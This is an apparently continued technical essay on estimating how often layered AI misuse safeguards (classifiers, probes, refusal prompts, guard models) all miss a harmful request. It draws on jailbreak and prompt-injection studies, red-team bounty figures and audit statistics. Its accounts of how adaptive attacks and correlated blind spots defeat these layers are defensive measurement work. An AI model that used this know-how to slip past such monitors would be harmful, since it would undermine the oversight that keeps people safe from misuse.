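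Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards, which separate tests cannot reveal. Luck in the search may explain much of the gap. Two runs against the model without safeguards each succeeded on about 74% of behaviors with a φ of 0.62, so both would succeed on about 67%. Predicting from separate runs would therefore underestimate the success rate by 7 points even with no safeguards, and the gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. With six separate searches, one is more likely to fail by luck. Whatever the cause, the prediction overstates the stack's safety.

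Llama 2 gave a similar result. The stack of six let through 6.3%, while the prediction was 1.3% and its best member let through 5.3%. With the guard model added, none of the 300 attempts succeeded, but this shows only that the search found nothing within its budget.

Several of these stacks let through slightly more attacks than their best safeguard did alone. This was possible because the worst-case limit is strict only when every test uses the same requests, and here each search produced its own prompts. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

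Layers appear to add more protection when attackers do not adapt to them. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of safeguards against five attacks chosen because they worked well on unprotected models. Three input classifiers reduced attack success by 54%, 70% and 80% on their own and by 94% together. The combination therefore left about 6% of the original attack success, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the classifiers failed independently and 20% under worst-case dependence.

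The two studies used different safeguards and models, so adaptation may not be the only reason their results differ. Luo and Han note that their selection may miss attacks aimed at particular defenses. Yang gives a similar warning about the near-zero correlation between rules and AI judges, because it was measured on actions that nobody had adapted to the safeguards. The low correlation should not reassure a developer facing an attacker who looks for actions that both safeguards miss.

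### The cost to people with harmless requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent the stack 100 harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8 of them without any safeguards. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one safeguard refused each of 60 prompts. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. It also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen to resemble harmful ones.

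When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the 100 prompts between them. They would have refused 81 if their refusals had been independent, so the refusals overlapped, which should have helped ordinary users. Running the safeguards together canceled this benefit. The refusal prompt and the aggregator both change what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The probes then read activations that the other safeguards had already altered.

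Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model caused most of the refusals of harmless prompts but improved security very little. The guard model alone refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts and let through 3.0% of the attacked behaviors. With all seven safeguards, refusals rose to 83 and attack success fell to 2.3%, a difference of two attempts in 300.

These refusal rates are too high for a commercial product, partly because the models are old. Llama 2 refused half of the matched harmless prompts before Alotaibi and Ahmed added any layers, and all of them with the full stack. The exact figures will not carry over to newer systems, but the same interactions could occur in any stack where one layer changes another layer's input.

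### Attacks change the miss rates too

The guard model was by far the best safeguard against the genetic search, letting through 3%. It let through 19% against the model-run attack, which evaluated only a thirtieth as many prompts, so a larger budget cannot explain the increase. Every other safeguard let through less under the model-run attack, as expected from its smaller budget.

A search that stops too early can also make a safeguard or model look stronger than it is. On Llama 2, a search against the bare model found prompts that got harmful answers from it 15% of the time. A second search started from those prompts and targeted the aggregator. The prompts it found got harmful answers from the same bare model 42% of the time, so the 15% mainly reflected where the first search had stopped.

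Other experiments have found larger shifts. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. One filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, but attacks that adapted to it succeeded 28.0% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only to 4.6%, so the effect also depends on the model behind the filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 published defenses. The original papers for most of the 12 had reported rates near zero.

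Some defenses withstand determined attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defenses against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

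That result supports using a different kind of layer, but leaking a secret is an unusually well-defined failure. It is much harder to write a fixed rule that recognizes every piece of dangerous advice.

### Why a worst-case assumption can still be too low

Attackers who search for inputs that get past every layer raise the joint miss rate toward the miss rate of the best layer, and they can also raise that layer's own miss rate. A worst-case dependence assumption accounts only for the first effect, so the joint miss rate it gives depends on which attacks the developer used to measure each layer.

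In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data for Vicuna, the worst case varies by a factor of seven:

| Attacks used to test each safeguard | Lowest single miss rate | Safeguard with that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search only | 3% | Guard model |
| Model-run attack only | 7% | Refusal prompt |
| Both, counting a behavior if either succeeds | 21% | Guard model |

The 21% is the share of attempts on which at least one of the two attacks got past the guard model (64 of 300). The two attacks mostly succeeded on different behaviors and overlapped on only three attempts. A developer who had used only the genetic search would have reported a worst case of 3%, with no reason to suspect that an attacker with a far smaller budget could get past the guard six times as often.

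The ranking of layers can change greatly from one attack to another. The refusal prompt was the best safeguard against the model-run attack, letting through 7%, but it gave no protection against the genetic search. The 7% might have been higher if the model-run attack had used more than 24 prompts per behavior.

The figure for the full stack could be lower than 21%, because the other six safeguards might stop some of the behaviors that got past the guard. But the separate tests cannot show how many, so a developer would have to use both attacks on the assembled stack to claim a lower figure.

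Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defense that minimizes the largest expected loss across everything the attackers might know or do. For safeguards, this would mean counting, for each layer, the behaviors that at least one known attack gets past it, and using the lowest total as the worst case for joint failure. That total covers only the attacks and budgets tested, so the developer has to measure the best layer again whenever someone finds a better attack.

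## Measuring joint failures on production traffic and in red-team tests

A developer can look for joint misses in production traffic (the requests real users send) or in red-team tests. Production traffic contains incidental and casual requests as they arrive, but determined attackers are rare in it, and a request that every layer misses leaves no flag to follow up. Red-team tests yield far more of the misses that matter, but the developer chooses the testers, their targets and their rewards, so the results may not hold for real attackers.

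### One system with both kinds of data

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports data from both production traffic and red-team tests for an Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system is a two-stage cascade. A probe reads the model's internal activations during every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that uses more compute. The system then decides whether to block the exchange based on a weighted average of the two scores.

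From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the cascade on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning it classified real requests but did not act on the results. The refusal rate was 0.05%, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

In the red-team test, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of 0.00505 per thousand queries.

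Neither figure is a joint miss rate. The refusal rate mixes harmful requests with false alarms and leaves out everything the cascade missed. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, m the cascade's miss rate and r the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, then

refusal rate = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)r

The refusal rate alone doesn't determine the miss rate, because it also depends on the false-alarm rate and the share of exchanges that are harmful. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, and the cascade refuses 500. Those 500 could include 95 of the harmful exchanges and 405 false alarms, or 10 harmful exchanges and 490 false alarms. The refusal rate is 0.05% in both cases, but the miss rate is 5% in the first and 90% in the second.

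Developers also change the refusal rate deliberately. Anthropic made Fable 5's cyber classifiers block more borderline requests than those of earlier models. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Reducing false positives lowers the refusal rate even if users send as many harmful requests as before.

### What the red-team figure counts

The red-team figure counts attack methods, while a joint miss rate counts requests. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants found one such attack, which therefore produced at least six harmful answers. An attack that produced only three would not be counted, although each answer would be a joint miss.

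The count of 198,000 queries includes first drafts, repeats and small variations. It leaves out queries from participants whose refusal rate was 5% or less, to filter out people who used their free access for other purposes. This filter would also remove a skilled tester who rarely triggered a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues give the same figures for three earlier systems:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production refusal rate |
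|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The counts are small, so chance could explain why the last system looks nearly four times as strong as the first. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. At the two middle systems' rates, that chance would be about 50%, so the comparison with them is even weaker. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two cascades.

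Red-team results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty program found an attack on the cascade of two classifiers that got answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Rewards affect which failures testers look for. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes payments of up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, an attack that works across most questions in a domain. More than 100 people a month took part, and could attack only eight set questions about biology. For the cascades, Anthropic had cut the rewards for narrower attacks, so testers had less reason to pursue or report a joint miss on a single question.

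Reviewers then decide which reports count. In the bounty test for the original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic received 113 jailbreak reports and kept 85. It removed reports that were not applicable, attacked the wrong domain or were later resubmitted.

### A second stage that sees only escalated traffic

A cascade has two parts but counts as one layer of a safeguard stack, alongside the model's own refusals and the account checks, because a harmful request gets past it if either part fails. The probe can fail to escalate the request, or the combined score can be too low after escalation. The cascade's miss rate therefore can't be lower than the share of harmful requests that the probe fails to escalate.

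Suppose a developer wants to know how well the second-stage classifier would work if it checked every request. Of 10,000 harmful requests, the probe escalates 9,000, and the classifier catches 8,900 of those. Its miss rate appears to be 1.1%, but it didn't run on the other 1,000, so the logs don't show how many of them it would have caught. Its miss rate on all 10,000 could be anywhere from 1%, if it would have caught all of them, to 11%, if it would have caught none. The joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that both layers miss, could correspondingly be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

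The classifier would probably do worse on requests that never reach it than on those that do, because requests that one layer misses tend to be hard for other layers too.

Cunningham and colleagues compared several classifiers on the same set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-team tests. The probe's scores correlated less with the second-stage classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and the second-stage classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than either did alone. This is good evidence that the probe picks up something different. But the correlation reflects how all the exchanges rank, while joint misses depend only on the few that both score too low. The researchers also chose the weights for the average on the same data they used to test it.

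### How common harmful requests are

The rarer harmful requests are, the more traffic a developer has to examine to measure how often the layers miss them. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) assumes that 1 transaction in 10,000 is malicious, so collecting 1,000 malicious examples means scanning 10 million transactions. The paper also reports that no known public dataset labels real traffic as benign or adversarial. Publishing such a dataset would reveal how much adversarial traffic got through, expose the company to legal risk and help attackers learn what detectors look for.

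The closest thing to a large audit followed a mistake that left Anthropic's blocking classifiers off on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarizes an August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message they had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

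That is fewer than one suspicious transcript for every two million exchanges, but most of these people were contractors doing paid work, so the figure is weak evidence about the public. The staff also read only what the scan had flagged, plus 30 of the red-team transcripts. If Sonnet 5 misses the same kinds of harm as the filters, harmful exchanges could remain among the transcripts the staff didn't read.

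*OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a honeypot, a set of decoy AI servers left exposed on the internet to attract attackers. The honeypot recorded 56,063 interactions with the models, of which 19 (about 1 in 3,000) were harmful prompts that tested the guardrails. Many of the others were automated checks that the server worked, so this rate does not describe ordinary chat traffic.

Misuse reports help to show what attackers do, but not how often they do it. For example, Anthropic's September threat intelligence report presents case studies of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that when a researcher shared examples of apparently dangerous output from Fable 5, the company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its safeguards. That finding is less reassuring if the review could not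 recognize requests that the safeguards had missed.

A developer who knows a classifier's error rates can correct its flag rate for them. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), which looks for unlabeled animal collisions in road accident records, uses an estimator that Forman introduced in 2008. In the notation above, it is

π = (refusal rate − r) / (1 − m − r)

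With a refusal rate of 0.05%, a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 0.04%, about 1 request in 8,000 is harmful. If the false alarm rate is 0.045% instead, the estimate falls to about 1 in 16,000. Few developers could measure false alarms that precisely. The formula also needs the miss rate on production requests, which is what the developer set out to learn.

### Shadow scoring

Shadow scoring means running every layer on every sampled request, whatever the other layers decide, which supplies the verdicts that a cascade would skip. Once reviewers label the harmful requests in the sample, the developer can count how many each layer missed and how many all the layers missed.

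In a cascade, sending a random sample of unescalated traffic to the second stage can require little extra computation. If the probe normally escalates 5.5% of traffic, sampling 1% of the rest increases the second stage's work by about 17%.

Some layers are harder to score this way. When an input classifier blocks a request, the model never replies, so the developer has to generate the reply offline to find out whether the model would have refused. Account checks are hard to score because a user might have sent different later requests if the earlier ones had succeeded. For layers that change the model's input, like the refusal prompt in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the developer also has to test the assembled stack.

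Developers can also replay red-team exchanges through every layer to measure the joint miss rate for those attacks. This overstates how well any new layer works, because the testers had no chance to adapt to it.

### What a test without misses proves

If a stack misses none of the harmful requests in a test, the joint miss rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

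upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This formula gives the 2,995 trials without a joint miss that Srivastava requires to claim a joint miss rate below 0.1%. If one joint miss occurs, the same claim requires about 4,740 trials. Srivastava also requires the developer to fix the acceptable rate before the test, so that no one can choose a threshold afterward to fit the result.

The trials have to be harmful requests. If only 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,995 exchanges has a 74% chance of containing no harmful requests. That sample would show no failures even if the service had no safeguards.

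The trials also have to be independent. Rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than separate requests. With k rewordings of each request and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, n trials are worth roughly

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If a developer tries 100 rewordings of each of 30 requests and ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 trials are worth about 59. A test without misses would then rule out only joint miss rates above about 5%. The 198,000 red-team queries against Anthropic's cascade are worth far fewer than 198,000 trials for the same reason.

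### Auditing unflagged traffic

Reviewers can find joint misses in production only by reading traffic that no layer flagged. In a stratified audit, they divide that traffic into groups by how suspicious it looks, read a larger share of the more suspicious groups, and scale the number of misses found in each group up to the group's full size.

For example, suppose a million exchanges fall into three groups:

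| Group | Exchanges | Labeled | Harmful among those labeled | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one layer | 500 | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Unflagged, with scores just below a threshold | 9,500 | 1,000 | 4 | 38 |
| Unflagged, with low scores | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

The layers appear to have missed 38 of 338 harmful exchanges, a joint miss rate of 11%. But even if reviewers find nothing harmful in a sample of 3,000 low-scoring exchanges, the rate among all low-scoring exchanges could still be 0.1%, which would mean almost 1,000 more harmful exchanges. The joint miss rate could then be as high as 77%, even before allowing for sampling error in the 38. Reviewers would have to label about 300,000 low-scoring exchanges and find nothing harmful to reduce the possible number of additional misses to 10.

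Dependence also does the most damage in the low-scoring group, because every layer scores those requests as harmless. Auditing only the near misses takes much less work but leaves out the joint misses that a developer most needs to know about.

Developers have been able to do some of this work. In the same February 2026 report, Anthropic explains that it once saw offline monitoring, in which slower classifiers examine traffic afterwards, as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks. It has since given this monitoring less priority for biological and chemical risks because the results were not actionable enough. That choice is reasonable for a developer that wants to stop attacks quickly, but it gives up one of the few sources of data on missed attacks.

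An audit also depends on complete records. The Next Web reports that on Anthropic's feedback platforms, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic. One fault therefore disabled a safeguard and hid the evidence that it was off. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks. Anthropic sends identical test prompts to several of its platforms to check that they block the same content. This can catch such faults, but only on the platforms the developer tests.

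### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between the two layers' catches to estimate how many harmful requests both missed. Ecologists developed the method to count animals they could not see, and engineers have used it to estimate how many defects remain in software after an inspection.

If layer A catches 900 harmful requests, layer B catches 800 and both catch 760, then 140 were caught only by A and 40 only by B. If the layers are independent, the number that both missed is

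140 × 40 / 760 ≈ 7

The two layers caught 940 different requests between them, out of a total of about 947, so the joint miss rate is 0.8%. The method takes little work because reviewers only have to confirm the requests that a layer flagged.

The classical estimate of how many harmful requests both A and B miss assumes the independence that the developer wants to test. With 947 harmful requests, A misses 5.0% and B misses 15.6%, and the estimated joint miss rate is the product of those rates, 0.8%, because the calculation assumes the product rule. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains that the data can't test this assumption, and that the estimate is too low when some requests are harder to catch than others.

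Capture–recapture can greatly underestimate how many dangerous actions both layers miss. Of 560 dangerous actions, each of Yang's two AI judges missed about 59, and both missed 29. A developer who saw only the actions that at least one judge caught would count about 30 caught by each judge alone and 471 caught by both. From those counts, capture–recapture would estimate that both judges missed about 2 actions, not 29. The method would have been close to correct for the judge and the text-matching rules, whose misses were nearly unrelated, but a developer can't tell which case applies without labels for what both layers missed.

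The error can also go the other way. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a count of citations in which one search looked for labels and another for names. Authors tend to use one or the other, so the two searches overlapped little and the estimate was too high. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* contains an extreme case. For the first half of 2026, it lists 12,614 child-safety reports from matches to known abuse material and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. The classifier's count by definition covers only material that the matching did not identify, so the overlap is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

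A range is more defensible than a single number. Multiplying the estimate of joint misses by the odds ratio between the layers' misses corrects it for dependence. In the example with 900 and 800 catches, an odds ratio of 1 gives 7 joint misses, and an odds ratio of 15, about the value for Yang's two judges, gives 110. The joint miss rate is therefore between 0.8% and 10.5% if the real odds ratio is between 1 and 15.

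A related method is better suited to red-team results. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates how often users will encounter undiscovered software defects. It divides the number of defects seen exactly once by the total number of encounters with defects. On average, this estimate is at least as high as the true rate. Suppose testers record 60 joint misses and sort them by the weakness exploited, and 12 weaknesses appear only once. The next joint miss then has roughly a 20% chance of involving a new weakness. The developer can use this estimate to judge whether more testing would be worthwhile, but it assumes that testers keep working in the same way.

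### Mistakes in the labels

All of these methods except the simplest counts of flags require someone to decide which exchanges are harmful. Human experts are expensive, so researchers often use AI judges, whose errors can easily outnumber the joint misses.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 examples from one dataset and 330 from another. Even the best judge wrongly marked 5.8% of unsuccessful attacks as successful in the first dataset and 3.9% in the second. If 1 of 1,000 replies is harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 3.9% of the rest would flag about 39 harmless replies, so the measured rate would be about 4% instead of 0.1%. Having people read every reply the judge flags removes most of that error.

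Judges can also miss harmful replies, and reviewing only flagged replies won't reveal those misses. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that a small AI judge could agree with a much stronger one on nearly four fifths of replies, yet report less than a twentieth as many successful jailbreaks, because it labeled replies that complied with harmful requests as evasive. People therefore also need to label a random sample of the replies the judge passes. This matters more when the safeguards are AI models too, because a judge with the same blind spots would overlook the requests that all of them missed.

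### A minimal protocol and its cost

A developer could measure the joint miss rate separately for each threat population with about 300 harmful cases from each. If no case gets through and the cases are independent, the developer can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If about 5% get through, the estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

A case means something different in each population. For incidental requests, it is one exchange. For casual misusers, it is one person with one goal and a few tries, because the chance of success depends on the whole sequence. For determined attackers, it is one tester with one goal and a fixed budget. The developer would run every layer on every request and have people label the exchanges in the table:

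| Population | Source of about 300 cases | What people label | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 3 million production exchanges, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | The 1% that a broad screen finds most suspicious, plus 3,000 of the rest at random | 33,000 |
| Casual | 300 recruits without special skills, each with up to four tries | Every reply | Up to 1,200 |
| Determined | 100 skilled testers with three goals each | Every reply that gets past all the layers, assuming ten per goal | 3,000 |

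Labeling all of the roughly 37,000 items would take around 1,240 hours at two minutes per label, less than the 1,736 hours that testers spent attacking Anthropic's cascade. It would take three times as long if three people labeled each exchange, as in one of the datasets Mu used.

The incidental figure would be the most expensive and the least certain. The screen should be as different as possible from the layers, or it will miss the same requests. Even if none of the random 3,000 exchanges were harmful, those the screen passed could still include almost 3,000 harmful ones, ten times the number the developer expected to find in total. Lowering that limit to 30 would take about 300,000 more labels. It would be cheaper to test the screen on 299 known harmful requests that read like ordinary ones. If it flags all of them, it misses fewer than 1% of such requests, but the developer has to assume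 that real incidental requests are similar.

The figure for determined attackers has a different weakness, because each tester is likely to use the same method on all three goals. If the correlation between a tester's results is 0.5, the 300 cases provide only as much information as 150 independent ones, and a test with no misses would rule out only rates above 2%. Recruiting 300 testers with one goal each would avoid this but cost much more.

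The developer would also have to repeat some of the work after every important change. Srivastava proposes recording which components each result depends on, so that an update invalidates only the results that use the changed components. A new model would affect all three joint miss rates, since every stack includes the model's own refusals. The request labels would still be valid, but people would have to label the new model's replies.

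## Combining the three populations in one risk estimate

Once a developer has miss rates for incidental, casual and determined requests, they usually combine them into a single estimate of the harm to expect from the service. In a stratified estimate, the developer calculates the expected harm from each population separately and adds the results. The developer can then use a different dependence assumption for each population and see which assumptions affect the total.

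### The formula

expected harm = Σ Nk · Jk · hk

For each population k, Nk is the number of harmful requests in a period such as a month, Jk is the joint miss rate, and hk is the average harm from one miss. A developer can measure Jk directly or calculate it from each safeguard's individual miss rate and a dependence assumption.

The expected harms from the populations can be added even if the populations aren't independent. If a jailbreak spreads from attackers to casual misusers, harm from both groups rises in the same month, but the expected total is still the sum of the two expected amounts. The dependence changes how much the total varies from month to month.

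### A million harmful requests

Suppose a service with two layers receives a million harmful requests a month. All figures in this example are invented. The layers are assumed to miss a smaller share of requests from casual misusers than from incidental users, because casual misusers' requests are blunter and easier to recognize.

| Population | Requests | Miss rates of the two layers | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses in the worst case | Harm per miss |
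|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 900,000 | 10% and 5% | 4,500 | 45,000 | 1 |
| Casual | 99,000 | 5% and 2% | 99 | 1,980 | 10 |
| Determined | 1,000 | 60% and 50% | 300 | 500 | 10,000 |

Assuming worst-case dependence for all three populations gives 47,480 joint misses. If the developer assumes worst-case dependence only for the determined requests and independence for the incidental and casual ones, the total is 5,099, about one-ninth as many.

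Using separate assumptions instead of the blanket one hardly changes the estimated harm, which falls by 1.2%, from 5,064,800 units to 5,005,490. Both totals include the same 500 misses involving determined attackers, which account for 5 million units.

Assuming independence for everyone has the opposite effect. The estimated number of misses falls only 4%, from 5,099 to 4,899, but estimated harm falls 40%, to about 3 million units. A developer who looked only at misses would think the assumption about attackers was unimportant.

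The result depends heavily on how much harm a determined attacker causes when missed. If that harm is 1,000 units instead of 10,000, the blanket assumption overstates the total harm by 12%. If it is 100 units, the assumption more than doubles the total.

A developer also has to multiply misses by harm for each population before adding the results. In this example, the average harmful request would cause 11.89 units of harm if it got through. Multiplying that average by the 47,480 worst-case misses gives about 565,000 units, a ninth of the correct worst-case figure. This estimate is too low because the most harmful requests are the ones the layers miss most often.

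### Partial dependence among incidental requests

Independence is probably too optimistic even for incidental requests, since Yang's AI judges had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 without an attacker. The next table varies only φ, the correlation between the layers' misses on incidental requests. It keeps independence for casual requests and the worst case for determined ones.

| φ for incidental requests | Incidental joint misses | All joint misses | Total harm (millions) |
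|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,500 | 5,100 | 5.005 |
| 0.1 | 10,400 | 11,000 | 5.011 |
| 0.3 | 22,200 | 22,800 | 5.023 |
| 0.43 | 29,800 | 30,400 | 5.031 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 45,000 | 45,600 | 5.046 |

A correlation of only 0.1 more than doubles the number of misses compared with independence. A correlation of 0.43, the value for one pair of Yang's judges, produces six times as many misses as independence but only 0.5% more harm.

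How carefully the developer should measure this correlation therefore depends on the decision it will inform. The correlation matters a great deal for estimating how many ordinary users will receive something harmful. But preventing five misses against determined attackers would reduce total harm more than moving all the incidental requests from worst-case dependence to independence.

### Counting requests, people or harm

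Repeated tries can enter the formula in two ways. The developer can count every try as a request and use the average joint miss rate per try, which gives the number of harmful answers. Or the developer can count people:

expected harm = Σ Mk · Sk · gk

Here Mk is the number of people with a harmful goal, Sk is the chance that at least one of a person's tries gets past every layer, and gk is the harm from one person who succeeds. Using the miss rate for a single try instead of Sk would leave out everyone who succeeds on a later try.

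Suppose that in the million-request example each incidental user sends one request, each casual misuser makes three tries, and ten determined attackers make 100 tries each. The relative size of the populations then depends on what the developer counts:

| Share of | Incidental | Casual | Determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 3.5% | 0.001% |
| Requests | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Joint misses, with separate assumptions | 88% | 2% | 10% |
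| Harm, with separate assumptions | 0.09% | 0.02% | 99.9% |

The total also depends on whether harm is counted per request or per person. In the example, each of the 500 harmful answers that the attackers received counted as 10,000 units of harm. That makes sense for a scammer who sends every fraudulent letter the model writes, but someone who needs one set of instructions gains little from receiving it 50 times.

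If each attacker's first success causes 10,000 units of harm and later successes cause none, ten attackers can cause at most 100,000 units instead of 5 million. Total harm falls to about 105,000 units, or 1/47 of the earlier figure. Incidental requests therefore matter more, and if each try is an independent draw, assuming worst-case dependence for everyone overstates the harm by 56%.

With 100 fresh draws each, all ten attackers would almost certainly succeed whether the joint miss rate was 30% or 50%, so the dependence assumption for determined attackers would make no difference to the number who succeed. In this example, what counts as one unit of harm matters far more than how the layers' misses overlap.

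### Why separating populations never loosens the worst case

Write p1k and p2k for the two layers' miss rates in population k, and wk for the population's share of requests. Then

Σ wk · min(p1k, p2k) ≤ min(Σ wk · p1k, Σ wk · p2k)

The left side applies the worst-case limit to each population and then averages the results. The right side pools all the requests and then applies the limit once. In each population, the lower of the two layers' miss rates can't exceed either rate, so the average of these lower rates can't exceed either layer's average miss rate. The left side is therefore no greater than the smaller of the two averages, which is the right side.

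Pooling the populations can greatly raise the upper limit on the share of requests that both layers miss. Suppose two populations send equal numbers of requests. The first layer misses 1% of requests from population A and 20% from population B, while the second misses 20% from A and 1% from B. Each layer misses 10.5% overall, so the pooled limit is 10.5%. Calculated separately, the limit is 1% for each population, and so 1% overall.

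The same thing can happen across types of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model was the stronger layer against the genetic search, and their refusal prompt was stronger against the model-run attack. If the two attacks were equally common, the pooled limit for this pair would be 11% and the separate limits would average 5%. These limits are approximate because each attack produced its own prompts.

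Statisticians use the same inequality when they can never observe two outcomes together, such as how one patient would do with and without a drug. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, prove that bounds calculated within groups and then averaged are never looser than pooled bounds. For this reason, *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) also calculates bounds within groups before averaging them.

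The two methods agree whenever the same layer has the lower miss rate in every population. In the million-request example, the second layer has the lower rate throughout, so both methods give 47,480 misses even though the miss rates vary widely. Sun and Zhang say the methods agree only if the probabilities are the same in every group, but that condition is too narrow.

Separating the populations can also raise the lower bound. Across all million requests, the two layers miss 9.6% and 4.7%, so it is possible that no request gets past both. But the layers miss 60% and 50% of determined requests, so at least 10% of those must get past both. That is at least 100 requests, which cause at least a million units of harm. The developer can therefore bound the monthly harm between 1 million and about 5.06 million units without any dependence assumption.

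The proof assumes the miss rates are exact. With limited data, the lower of two estimated rates tends to be too low, because one layer may look better by luck. If two layers each miss 5% of requests and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 300, the lower estimate will average about 4.3%. The developer can avoid this error by using half the data to choose the better layer and the other half to measure its miss rate. Sun and Zhang similarly recommend fitting and evaluating their estimates on different parts of the data.

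### How pooling creates correlation

Pooling populations can make layers look dependent even if they fail independently within each one. Under independence within each population, the joint miss rate for all requests is Σ wk · p1k · p2k. Write p1 and p2 for the layers' average miss rates. Subtracting the product of those averages gives

Σ wk · p1k · p2k − p1 · p2 = Σ wk · (p1k − p1) · (p2k − p2)

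You can check this by multiplying out the brackets on the right. Because the weights add up to 1 and p1 and p2 are weighted averages, the right side then simplifies to the left. The right side is the covariance from Littlewood and Miller's formula, calculated across populations instead of individual requests.

In the million-request example, assuming independence within each of the three populations gives 4,899 joint misses, while multiplying the pooled miss rates gives about 4,537. The gap is small because only 1,000 of the requests are determined, but those requests account for 63% of the covariance.

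The gap can be much larger in a test set. Suppose a developer tests the same two layers on equal numbers of incidental and determined requests. The layers are still independent within each population, but φ for the whole test is 0.26, compared with 0.006 for the traffic in the example. Neither value describes how the layers work together on any one kind of request, so a correlation from a mixed benchmark does not apply to production.

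The same problem affects stacks with more layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates how often six kinds of request would get past several layers, using invented detection rates and assuming that the layers fail independently within each kind. Three layers miss 40%, 30% and 50% of direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the system's instructions, so together they let through 6%. The same layers miss every attempt to retrieve a document that the user isn't allowed to see, because only an access check can stop those attempts.

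If the two kinds were equally common, 53% of requests would get past all three layers. Averaging each layer's miss rates across the two kinds and then multiplying the averages gives only 34%. The calculation therefore has to separate requests that a layer can recognize from those it cannot, even when they come from the same attacker.

Separating the populations removes only the correlation caused by differences between them, so it doesn't justify assuming that layers fail independently within each one. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that several layers may all fail to understand the same language.

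### A safety case based on persistence

Clymer and colleagues use a continuous version of the stratified estimate in their misuse safety case. Instead of dividing people into a few populations, they use a distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying:

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts to cause large-scale harm, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how common attempts of length t are, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. Each short range of t is in effect a small population with its own chance of success. Success requires everything needed to cause the harm, including the work that remains after the safeguards have failed.

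In this model, safeguards reduce risk by slowing people down. For example, suppose a novice sends two requests a day and would have a 5% chance of success after 30 days without safeguards. If the safeguards add 40 days of work to getting the same 60 requests answered, the novice reaches a 5% chance only after 70 days, and anyone who gives up earlier has a lower chance.

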